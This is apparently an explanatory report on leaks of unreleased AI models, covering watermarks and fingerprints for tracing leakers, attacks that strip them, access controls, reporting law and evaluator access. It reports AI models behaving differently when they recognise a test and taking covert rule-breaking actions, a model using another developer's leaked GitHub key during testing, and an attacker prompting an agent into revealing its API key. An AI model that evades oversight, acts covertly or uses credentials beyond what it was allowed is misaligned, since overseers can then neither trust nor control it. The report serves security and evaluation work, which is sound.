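| Random | Yes | 55.8 | 8.9% |
| Plausible but uncommon | No | 58.0 | 97.1% |
| Plausible but uncommon | Yes | 61.1 | 77% |

The precautions improved performance but made the marks easier to lose. With 8,192 marks, just over 60% survived.

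Losing some marks matters less when there are many. Suppose the developer picks each reply at random from k candidates, tests M prompts, and claims the model only if more than m replies match. The chance of wrongly claiming an unrelated model is at most

exp(−(2/M)(m − M/k)²).

If k is 3 and the developer requires more than half the replies to match, this limit is about 0.4% with 100 prompts and less than one in 10²⁴ with 1,000. The calculation assumes the developer has kept its random choices secret.

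### How long a code needs to be

A developer can tell recipients' copies apart by giving each one a different combination of marks. If each mark is either present or absent, n marks give 2ⁿ combinations. A developer with 40 recipients therefore needs at least six marks, since five give only 32 combinations and six give 64.

With six marks, each code differs from six others by only one mark. If the developer assigned the codes at random, an average of 3.7 of those six would belong to other recipients, so losing a single mark could easily lead the developer to blame the wrong organisation.

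Longer codes make false matches less likely because most of the possible codes go unused. With 20 marks, there are 2²⁰ possible codes, or 1,048,576. If the developer assigns codes to 40 recipients at random, the chance that any of them matches a given unrelated code is at most 40/2²⁰, or about 0.004%.

That figure assumes the developer can read all 20 marks correctly. Further training may erase some of them, and an erased mark looks the same as one that was never there. The developer can avoid this confusion by planting one of two set replies for every prompt. If the suspect model gives neither, the developer knows that the mark is unreadable and can ignore it. Otherwise, it has to tolerate some wrong marks, which makes a chance match much more likely. For 40 recipients, the limits are:

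| Marks in the code | Condition of the marks | Highest chance that an innocent recipient matches |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | All readable | 0.004% |
| 20 | 5 unreadable | 0.12% |
| 20 | 10 unreadable | 3.9% |
| 20 | Developer accepts up to 3 wrong | 5.2% |
| 40 | 20 unreadable | 0.004% |
| 60 | Developer accepts up to 9 wrong | 0.00006% |

Accepting three wrong marks out of 20 greatly raises the chance of a false match because 1,351 different codes then count as matches. Accepting nine wrong marks out of 60 allows the same proportion of errors, but a false match is far less likely.

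### Marking each copy

Two methods published in 2026 avoid the expense of training each recipient's copy separately. The first, described in *EmbTracker* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2026), is for organisations that train a model together without sharing their data. A central server repeatedly sends them the model, so any of them could leak it.

A language model stores a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token in its vocabulary. The server trains one embedding that makes the model give a set response, then copies it to a different token in each organisation's version. In Llama 2 7B, this changes 4,096 numbers out of about seven billion. To trace a leak, the server tries every organisation's token on the suspect model and looks for the set response. The method identified the source nearly 100% of the time and typically changed performance by no more than 1–2%. However, Zhao and colleagues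 assume that the organisations don't know about the marks and don't work together.

The second method is for mixture-of-experts models, in which a component called a router chooses the experts for each token. *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (Liu, Shin and Wang, 2026) uses secret phrases that make the router choose particular experts. The standard code has 16 positions with four possible values each, giving about 4.3 billion codes. The developer trains 64 small adjustments to the weights, one for each value at each position. It then makes each recipient's copy by adding the 16 adjustments that match the recipient's code, with no further training.

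Liu and colleagues tested the method on five models with up to 10,000 recipients. When they had the weights of an unaltered copy, the method always identified the right recipient. They could also read the code from the model's answers. Using 128 requests per copy, they completely recovered 234 of 240 codes from text alone. With token probabilities, they recovered 239.

Marked models kept 96.9% of their original accuracy on average across four kinds of task. On a reading test, though, DeepSeek-V2-Lite's score fell from 45.7% to 38.3%, while Qwen3's rose from 63.8% to 67.3%. An early customer deciding whether to buy a model might reasonably object to testing a copy noticeably worse than the original.

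### Recipients who pool their copies

Recipients who work together can compare their copies for differences, which are likely to include the marks. Suppose one has the six-mark code 000001 and another has 000010. They could choose a value from either copy at each position and produce 000011, which may belong to an innocent third recipient. Designers of such codes usually make the marking assumption, which is that a group can only use values that at least one member has at each position.

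Gábor Tardos published a code in 2003 that makes it easier to trace groups of recipients who combine their copies to hide the source of a leak. For each position in the code, the developer randomly chooses how common each value will be, then assigns values to recipients with those probabilities. Each recipient gets a score for how well their code fits the leaked copy, and rare values count for more because few innocent recipients have them. *Worst case attacks against binary probabilistic traitor tracing codes* (2009) notes that the chance of accusing an innocent person is never zero. Tardos did not design his code for AI models, but *Towards Traitor Tracing in Black-and-White-Box DNN Watermarking with Tardos-based Codes* (Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González, 2023) uses it to trace leaked neural networks from their answers.

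Nasery, Hayase and colleagues use a simpler system, in which each copy has a random selection of the marks. They simulated 2,048 copies, each with a 24.3% chance of containing any given mark. When three recipients pooled their copies, the researchers almost always identified at least one of the three recipients if there were more than 2,048 marks in total, or about 500 per copy.

This works because the three copies have some marks in common. With 2,048 marks, all three would share about 29 (2,048 × 0.243³). If all three copies give the same reply to a prompt, the group can't tell by comparing them that the reply is a mark. Each guilty recipient's copy has all of these shared marks, while an innocent recipient's has about seven of them on average.

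Larger groups have far fewer marks in common. In the researchers' mathematical guarantee, the number of marks needed grows in proportion to

2ᴷ × Kᴷ⁺¹ × log(N/δ),

where K is the largest group the developer wants to trace, N is the number of recipients and δ is the acceptable chance of failure. Increasing K from two to three multiplies the requirement by about 20. Increasing N from 40 to 10,000, with a 1% chance of failure, multiplies it by only 1.7. The guarantee covers finding one member of the group, not all of them.

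Liu and colleagues tested what happens when a group averages the weights of its copies. In each cell below, the first number is the largest group in which they correctly identified every member in every trial, and the second is the largest in which they always identified at least one.

| Code | 100 recipients | 1,000 recipients | 10,000 recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 positions, 4 values | 5 / 8 | 2 / 3 | 0 / 0 |
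| 16 positions, 4 values | 20 / 30 | 8 / 8 | 5 / 5 |
| 32 positions, 4 values | 64 / 100 | 16 / 20 | 8 / 8 |
| 12 positions, 16 values | 64 / 100 | 50 / 64 | 20 / 20 |

The short code failed with 10,000 recipients even when only two of them worked together. The group of 100 included every recipient, so that result can't show whether the method avoids accusing innocent ones. The test required the leaked weights. It covered only groups that averaged their copies, and a group that combined them in another way might be harder to trace. The method identifies no one when different groups could have produced the same result.

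### How well marks withstand removal

A mark may survive accidental damage but not a deliberate attempt to remove or hide it. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) tested ten kinds of planted and natural fingerprints against an attacker who has the weights, knows how the method works and offers the model to the public, but doesn't know the secret prompts. The most successful attacks hid every fingerprint for eight methods, 94% for another and 65% for the last, although the abstract describes all ten methods as completely defeated. The models usually kept at least 90% of their usefulness.

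The eight methods attacked included Xu and colleagues' and the one that planted 24,576 marks. Nasery had helped develop the second, so he was attacking his own work. Planting more marks does little to protect against an attack that hides all of them.

The study covered only tests that send prompts to a model. A developer that obtains the leaked file may be able to find marks in the weights even if they no longer affect the model's answers. After one of the alterations Liu and colleagues tried, they could identify as few as 12% of copies among 10,000 recipients from the router's choices, but still identified every copy from the weights.

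Their method also withstood ordinary further training, with at least 98% of the marks still readable. But that training lasted only 300 steps with two examples each, much less than a determined thief could do. The method is also newer than the ten that Nasery, Contente and colleagues attacked, and the developers of those ten had considered them robust too.

### The Miqu watermark

When Arthur Mensch of Mistral confirmed the Miqu leak in January 2024, he described the file as "quantised (and watermarked)". VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model* and The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reported this. Mensch didn't explain what the watermark was or name the customer whose employee had leaked the file. Mistral does not seem to have described the watermark since, and nobody appears to have published a test of it.

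"Watermarked" could mean that Mistral planted secret prompts, altered the weights directly, or made the model favour certain words in its answers. Mistral might also have put the same mark in every copy, which would have helped it recognise its model but not identify the customer who leaked it.

Mensch blamed a customer's employee, so Mistral evidently believed it knew roughly where the file came from. A mark specific to each customer could explain this, but so could a confession or a call from the customer. Only a few customers had the model, so Mistral may have worked out the source by asking them.

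In *Might consider attribution*, a discussion thread on Hugging Face, one user asked whether the leaker had avoided the watermark by quantising the model, which rounds its weights. Another replied that Mistral had given partners a quantised version, although the leaker might have quantised it again. If Mistral did supply a quantised version, it could have added the mark after quantising or checked that the mark survived. Nobody from Mistral answered the question in the thread. Miqu is therefore evidence that a developer said it had marked an early customer's copy, but not that the mark identified the customer.

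### Evidence against a suspected leaker

A mark identifies the recipient of a copy, who may not be the person who leaked it. The recipient is usually an organisation where many employees may be able to read the file. A thief could also have taken the file from the organisation or from the cloud company that stores it. The 0.004% chance calculated above covers only coincidental matches. If there is a 5% chance that a thief took the copy, lengthening the code from 20 marks to 200 does not change it.

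The developer or one of its employees could also frame a recipient. With Liu and colleagues' method, anyone who has the original model, the adjustments and the list of codes can quickly produce a copy with any recipient's mark. An employee could avoid suspicion by leaking a copy with a customer's mark.

Zhao and colleagues partly address this by having each organisation sign a message with its own private key. A fixed calculation turns the signature into the organisation's secret token. The server and an independent certification authority then test the suspect model together. The developer therefore can't choose a token after the leak and claim it belonged to a particular organisation. But the server has every organisation's token, so a dishonest person with access to the server could still put one organisation's mark in another copy.

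A developer could give its list of codes and secret prompts to a trusted third party before distributing the model. Xu and colleagues suggest that a third party might be necessary to stop developers from falsely claiming other people's models. The third party could run the test and include unmarked models and other recipients' copies, so that the developer can't report only the result that supports its accusation. It would also need to know how the developer protects marked copies, because recording the codes early doesn't prevent someone from misusing them later.

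How much evidence a developer needs depends on what it plans to do. A match between a reseller's traffic and a tester's account is enough to suspend the account while the developer investigates, since it can restore access later. Naming the tester publicly, ending a contract or going to court should require evidence of what that person did.

*Exploring Federated Learning Dynamics for Black-and-White-Box DNN Traitor Tracing* (2024) proposes collecting evidence in two stages. The owner first uses the model's answers to identify at least one member of a group, then uses that result to request the full weights and identify the others. Liu and colleagues also treat the weights as the main evidence and the answers as support, and expect an owner to obtain the weights by means such as a court order. This approach is sensible, but a court may want more than matching answers before ordering anyone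 to hand over a model.

Liu and colleagues also cite earlier work for the idea that identifying one member of a group is enough to hold all of them accountable. That works only if that member or further evidence identifies the others. Even a match in the weights doesn't show who copied the file, and the developer usually can't tell from its own records. The recipient may have logs of who opened or copied the file and when, but it also has an interest in the outcome, so an outside investigator should preserve and examine the logs.

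## What the leaks show about access controls

Logs and marks help a developer trace a leak. To prevent one or end it quickly, the developer relies on identity checks, contracts, separate logins, spending limits and somebody noticing odd behaviour. Developers and evaluators have published many of their rules, but these mostly describe what should happen, so the known leaks give a better idea of which controls matter.

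### Selection and confidentiality

Testers usually start with an application or an invitation. OpenAI's *Early access for safety testing*, for example, invited safety researchers to apply to try the company's next models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets out the company's criteria for evaluators, who need experience assessing advanced models and shouldn't own shares in the company they assess or depend on it for money. These criteria make an evaluation more trustworthy, but they have little to do with whether one of the evaluator's employees will share a login.

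The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can voluntarily follow to comply with the AI Act, asks for background checks on certain employees and contractors. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the checks apply to people who have, or might reasonably obtain, access to an unreleased model's weights or the systems that manage them. A contractor who only sends requests through an account might not be covered. The person who let a Discord group use Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 was a contractor with a working account, and a background check might not have found anything wrong.

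Testers sign a confidentiality agreement. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes extracts from its contracts. Under these contracts, everything an unreleased model produces and the tester's own findings from using it are confidential. Testers need OpenAI's written approval before they publish, and OpenAI reviews their drafts for confidential information and factual accuracy.

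The contracts count "versions and snapshots" of a model as unreleased if they are still not public when the tester wants to publish. A tester who tried an early checkpoint may therefore have to keep its answers private, including any that could help outsiders verify a leak, even after OpenAI releases the finished product.

Confidentiality terms work best on people who have something to lose and expect the developer to catch them if they leak. The researchers Meta approved for LLaMA had accepted a licence, but somebody still posted the files.

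METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, has described its day-to-day secrecy practices in more detail than most organisations. It gives each unreleased model an animal code name, such as "playful-panda", which staff use even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it refers to. New employees practise answering awkward questions. METR also warns them about less obvious slips, such as naming a project in a calendar entry that appears on a meeting-room screen, or betting on a prediction market using knowledge from work. If staff deny having access to one model, a later refusal to comment on another can look like confirmation.

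### Accounts and testing environments

At METR, only the researchers evaluating an unreleased model can send it requests or read its answers. METR's own server checks a digital pass with every request, and most METR services accept logins only from approved devices. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) suggests two further controls that are common in other industries: accounts that expire after a set time, and access limited to what each evaluator's job requires.

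If a contractor needs two weeks to evaluate Claude Opus 4.6, the developer could set up an account that works only for that model, from one registered laptop, for those two weeks. Someone who borrowed the account, as the Discord group did, couldn't use it to reach Mythos Preview.

Many tests also need a closed environment, a set of machines with no connection to the outside world. In the summer of 2026, models under test reached real outside systems, which showed how easily a developer and a tester can disagree about whether an environment is closed. Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with its evaluation partner. Claude's instructions stated that it had no internet access, but it did.

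Britain's AISI, by contrast, deliberately gave models internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would, but didn't tell them exactly how they could use it. According to OpenAI, its model GPT-5.6 Sol then used a GitHub access key that another developer's model had left in public view. Nobody leaked a model in either case, but a tester's key to an unreleased model could leak from a poorly isolated environment in much the same way. OpenAI promised to review its expectations for isolation, credential handling, monitoring and incident reporting.

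### Spending limits, monitoring and revocation

In August 2026, METR (2026) described the theft of one of its API keys that March. One of its researchers was running AI agents on a personal rented server that was meant to require a Google login. A fault in the app, much of which AI had written, silently turned the login off. An attacker found the server, prompted one of the agents to reveal its API key, and used the key for three weeks. The usage would have cost about $600,000 at normal prices.

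The key worked only for public models, so this wasn't a leak of an unreleased one, but the incident shows in unusual detail why an evaluator might not notice someone else using its account. METR was used to very heavy traffic and odd error messages, especially when testing models before release. Its dashboard didn't show everyone when the developer's server was rejecting requests for exceeding a limit. The developer had given METR free credits, so METR got no bill, and that kind of key couldn't have a spending limit.

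A loss of $600,000 over three weeks averages nearly $29,000 a day. A limit of $5,000 a day would have kept the total to about $105,000. An alert at the same level might have exposed the thief on the first day, provided METR's own work didn't set it off so often that staff ignored it. METR has since added alerts where it can and tried to eliminate false alarms.

The theft happened weeks after METR published its description of its security. METR had also earned a SOC 2 Type I certificate, for which an auditor examines the design of an organisation's controls as of a single date. Such an audit can't show whether a researcher will later put a key on a personal server.

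In May, after a tip-off, METR found that attackers were probing its public systems and trying to trick its staff. They seemed to want money and may have been looking for access to advanced models. METR had also accidentally exposed a database containing some answers from non-public models. An independent researcher reported the exposure, and METR found no sign that the attackers had used it. Attackers evidently have reason to target evaluators for their access, even if every employee is honest.

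However, a strict limit on how many tokens testers can use could make a dangerous model look safe. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites an AISI hacking test in which raising a model's budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved its performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the larger budget.

A limit high enough for such a test also allows a lot of resale. If a reseller's typical customer uses 20,000 input tokens and 5,000 output tokens per request, 100 million tokens would cover 4,000 requests. The developer would need to look at the pattern of use as well as the total, because one long hacking exercise doesn't look much like 4,000 short questions about unrelated everyday topics.

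That comparison is harder if the developer can't read the requests. OpenAI gives some evaluators "zero-data retention", meaning it doesn't keep their prompts or the model's answers. Evaluators have good reason to want this, because if their test questions end up in a developer's training data, later models may score well by remembering the answers. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, argue that outside testing must protect both sides' secrets. A developer that keeps no text can still count tokens and record network addresses.

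Whoever does the monitoring also has to alert the other parties promptly. AISI's hacking test began on 25 July, and its security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July. AISI contained the activity within about an hour but didn't tell OpenAI until 3 August. A six-day delay would be long if a key were stolen, because only the developer can cancel it.

Cancelling a key is usually easier than noticing that it has been misused. OpenAI shut down the public Sora page in about three hours because the artists had announced what they were doing. The Discord group reportedly still had Mythos Preview after two weeks. Shorter-lived credentials help in cases like the Discord group's because they expire even if nobody has noticed a problem. METR has adopted them since suffering a theft.

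### RAND's security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights*, an influential 2024 report from the research organisation RAND, defines five security levels according to the attackers that a developer could probably stop. Sella Nevo wrote it with colleagues including Dan Lahav, a co-founder of Irregular.

| Level | Attackers the developer can probably stop | Rough scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
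| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking groups | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

RAND's measures include keeping fewer copies of the weights, giving fewer people access to them and preparing for dishonest employees. In 2025 Google DeepMind used RAND's security levels to describe how well it should protect models with particular dangerous abilities. A draft of the EU code that year named SL3 as a minimum, but the final version describes the attackers to defend against instead of citing RAND.

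RAND's security levels are a poor guide to access leaks because they measure how hard it is to steal weights. A company could keep its weights at SL4 and still lose control of an account that can use the model. The Discord group had about the same resources as the attackers RAND calls amateurs, yet it used a model that Anthropic had restricted partly to keep it away from much more capable attackers.

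### Whether the law requires a report

A developer that discovers an access leak may have no legal duty to tell anyone. European and American rules focus on serious harm or stolen weights, and quiet use of someone else's account does not clearly count as either.

*Recital 115* of the EU AI Act comes closest to describing the problem. It says developers of the most powerful models should guard against "accidental model leakage", "unauthorised releases" and "unauthorised access or model theft". This passage covers protection, while the duty to report applies when a model causes a "serious incident", which the Act defines by its consequences, such as a death, serious damage to property or the disruption of critical infrastructure.

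The Code of Practice is more specific. Developers who sign it must report within five days of "a serious cybersecurity breach", according to the law firm BCLP. The theft of weights would count, but it is doubtful that the Discord group's use of Mythos Preview would, since the group used a genuine account and says it built simple websites. A developer could reasonably argue that this was a breach of contract and not a serious breach of security.

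Developers can choose another way to comply with the Act, but the code will probably influence what regulators expect. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gave 2 August 2026 as the date when the European Commission could begin to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. According to the code's introductory text, which appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the information that would explain an incident may have been lost or overwritten by the time a developer learns of it. The text also includes the reassurance that a report "is not an admission of wrongdoing".

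California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, requires large developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The definition includes "unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of, the model weights", but only if it "results in death or bodily injury", so theft of the weights alone doesn't meet that part of the definition. An access leak doesn't involve the weights, so it would have to qualify another way, for instance by contributing to a catastrophe.

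The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 listed "unauthorized use of a frontier model" among the incidents that developers had to report within 72 hours. That wording covers an access leak, but developers would have had to report one only if it provided "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". A few people using a leaked model to build websites might not have met that condition. The governor signed the bill that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law, so the June wording is a poor guide to what developers now have to report.

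In October 2026, the White House task force announced that developers must report security incidents. This requirement might go further, depending on how officials define an incident. Otherwise, the public will mostly learn of access leaks from journalists, the people who got in, or developers who choose to disclose them.

### Which controls failed

The table below lists each recorded leak with the control that seems to have failed. The third column is a judgement about what would have helped, and missing facts could change that judgement for several leaks.

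| Leak | What failed | What might have stopped or shortened it | What isn't publicly known |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA weights, 2023 | Meta gave approved applicants complete copies and relied on a licence | Access through a server; a different mark in each copy might have deterred the leaker | Who posted the files, and whether Meta had approved that person |
| Miqu weights, January 2024 | An early customer's employee could take a copy of the file | Access through an API, or a customer system that blocked copying | The customer's controls, and whether Mistral's watermark identified the customer |
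| Sora access, November 2024 | Testers could connect their access to a public web page | A limit on each account and an alert for many new users | Whether OpenAI could have blocked the protesters without stopping everyone |
| Anthropic's draft posts, March 2026 | A publishing system made files public by default | Making files private by default | Who else read the files before Fortune did |
| Claude Mythos Preview access, April 2026 | A contractor's account reached a model that its holder shared with others | A permission check for each model, approved devices and short-lived credentials | Whether the contractor had permission for this model, and when the access ended |
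| Claude Oceanus access, June 2026 (alleged) | Not established | If it happened, monitoring for resale and a test purchase from the reseller | Whether anyone resold the model at all |
| Model names in catalogues, settings, bills and responses, October and November 2026 | Companies put real names into systems that outsiders could see | Code names until launch | How most of the entries became visible |

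Most of the remedies in the third column are ordinary and fairly easy to adopt. Refusing to hand over weights is harder, because some customers and researchers can't do their work through an API. Meta, for example, wanted academics to study how LLaMA worked inside, and a server that returned only text would have been useless for much of that research.

That column does not include better selection of the people given access. The LLaMA poster may have been an approved researcher, and the people behind the Miqu, Sora and Mythos Preview leaks all had some form of genuine access or worked for a company that did. A stricter check might have kept one of them out, but nothing published about them suggests what it would have found.

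### Fewer testers or deeper tests

Letting fewer people in makes a leak less likely. If each person has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing one, cutting a programme from 300 people to 30 reduces the overall chance from about 26% to 3%. Shorter trials limit the damage from a leak. The Discord group got in on the first day, so a one-week trial wouldn't have kept it out, but it might have halved the time the group had with the model.

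Charnock and colleagues favour giving evaluators more access but also set out the security case against it. They divide access into three kinds. With black-box access, an evaluator can only send prompts and read the replies. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as token probabilities. White-box access allows an evaluator to examine the model's internal calculations and train it further.

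Each increase in access gives a leaker more to reveal. Token probabilities can expose the size of a model's hidden state. An evaluator who has studied the safety filters knows how to get around them. Somebody with a version that never refuses could use it for a cyberattack. An evaluator who works for several developers might unintentionally reveal one developer's methods to another.

Charnock and colleagues mention supervised document rooms, escorts and staff screening as ways to reduce these risks. A room where people can't bring phones or take files away would make it much harder to copy weights or lend out a login. Such a room wouldn't suit the members of Project Glasswing, who used Mythos Preview on their own software, because a bank, for example, is unlikely to bring all its code to Anthropic's office.

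Restrictions already limit what evaluators can learn. AISI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its 2025 release, according to Charnock and colleagues. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, names Apollo, METR and the American government's testing centre as evaluators that lack the time and access to test rigorously.

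The best argument for deeper access is that models increasingly recognise tests and may behave better during them. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3 and counted how often it then took a covert action, such as secretly breaking a rule. Removing its remarks about being in a test raised the rate from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting such remarks in another set of runs lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%.

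An evaluator with an ordinary API account can't edit a model's reasoning, so it would have seen only the better behaviour. Reading the reasoning isn't always enough to tell whether a model recognises a test, so an evaluator may also need to examine the model's internal activity. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview wrote about being in a test 0.8% of the time, while its internal activity suggested that it recognised a test 6.5% of the time.

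Apollo would gain from the access it recommends, but it isn't the only source of the evidence, since OpenAI took part in the first experiment and Anthropic reported the second result. The evidence supports deep access for a few skilled evaluators. It doesn't show that thousands of people need access to an unreleased model, or that evaluators need their own copy of the weights. A developer can keep the weights on its own servers and let evaluators test the model's internal calculations through a restricted API. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) examine how to secure such remote tests.

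Developers have sometimes given deep access without handing over a model. OpenAI let AISI use versions with some guardrails removed, try unreleased safety filters, turn off individual protections and read the reasoning of the models that monitor users. OpenAI did extra work to secure that access.

It is reasonable to protect such versions more strictly than ordinary ones. But the known leaks are a poor reason to cut back independent safety testing, since nobody has publicly traced one to METR, Apollo or AISI. The Mythos Preview leak did come through a contractor who evaluated models, but it mainly shows a need for better account controls.

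Timing matters as well as depth. UK AISI recommends testing at several points in a model's life, including when a model in training passes the previous best and when somebody adds a major new tool. A single short trial before launch would miss later changes, as well as dangers inside the company, where staff may use a model for months before anyone else does. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final checkpoint couldn't have caught the July 2026 incident involving Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

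### Evaluators inside the company

Developers can get deeper tests without sending models out by having outside evaluators work inside the company. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that every leading developer give a team of outsiders ongoing, "employee-like access". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed his own company to the plan at once and compared the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) made embedded evaluators one of five principles for new legislation.

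EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six METR employees began working in Anthropic's offices in October, on equipment the company supplied. For a 2025 review, Anthropic had instead given METR unredacted internal documents, written answers and interviews with important staff. Evaluators who work inside the company can look for evidence themselves and don't have to know in advance which document to request.

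The arrangement should make several kinds of leak less likely. Anthropic manages the laptops, keeps the logs and can cancel all six logins, and the weights don't have to leave its systems. The arrangement also doesn't use researchers' personal servers, like the one that exposed METR's key. But employee-like access lets the six people learn far more than API accounts would, so a leak by one of them could be worse.

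The main drawback so far is that the public can learn less. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to disclose the cuts and whether its findings depended on them, so readers know what kind of evidence is missing but can't check it.

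Repeating the work is difficult for the same reason. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Another group could repeat a test on a public model, but not six people's investigation of a company's private records. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture and has held early talks with Hugging Face. Having several evaluators would allow some checking, but each new team gives more people deep access.

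Embedding doesn't prevent leaks through early customers, who have caused at least as much trouble. A bank that wants to use a model to find flaws in its software still needs an account, which its employees and contractors can share.

### Models that no partner holds whole

A developer can also divide a model's weights among several organisations so that none of them ever has a complete copy. A partner that runs only the first third of a model can't leak the rest. But the partners could pool their parts, or a thief could steal from each in turn.

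To make this harder, the system can keep changing the parts in ways that cancel out. For example, one partner's part might multiply a number by 6 and the next partner's might multiply the result by 0.5, so that together they multiply it by 3. The system picks a random number, such as 4, then multiplies the first part's weight by it and divides the second's by it. The weights become 24 and 0.125, which together still multiply by 3. A thief who stole the first part before the change and the second after it would have 6 and 0.125, which together multiply by 0.75. Real models use large tables of numbers, but the principle is the same.

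In experiments on two small models, with about half a billion and one billion weights, 10,000 such changes left the models' prediction quality essentially unchanged. Changing the parts every 30 seconds made the models 3% slower to respond and used 10% more graphics processor memory. Repairing a mismatched set of stolen parts with further training took at least 60% as much text as training a new model from scratch.

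These overheads look modest, though they add to the overhead of running one model across several organisations' machines. The leading models are hundreds of times larger than those in the experiments. The design also assumes that the partners don't all combine their parts at the same moment, and it can't work on a classified network cut off from everyone else.

Secure enclaves, protected areas of a processor that hide data even from the machine's owner, could let a partner run a model without being able to read its weights. But Charnock and colleagues note that current versions for evaluations require all parties to be online at once, and that such privacy tools need to become more efficient before developers can rely on them for large models.

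Either design might have prevented a leak like Miqu, in which a customer's employee had a file to copy. The Discord group would still have gotten in, because a borrowed login works even when the weights can't be stolen.
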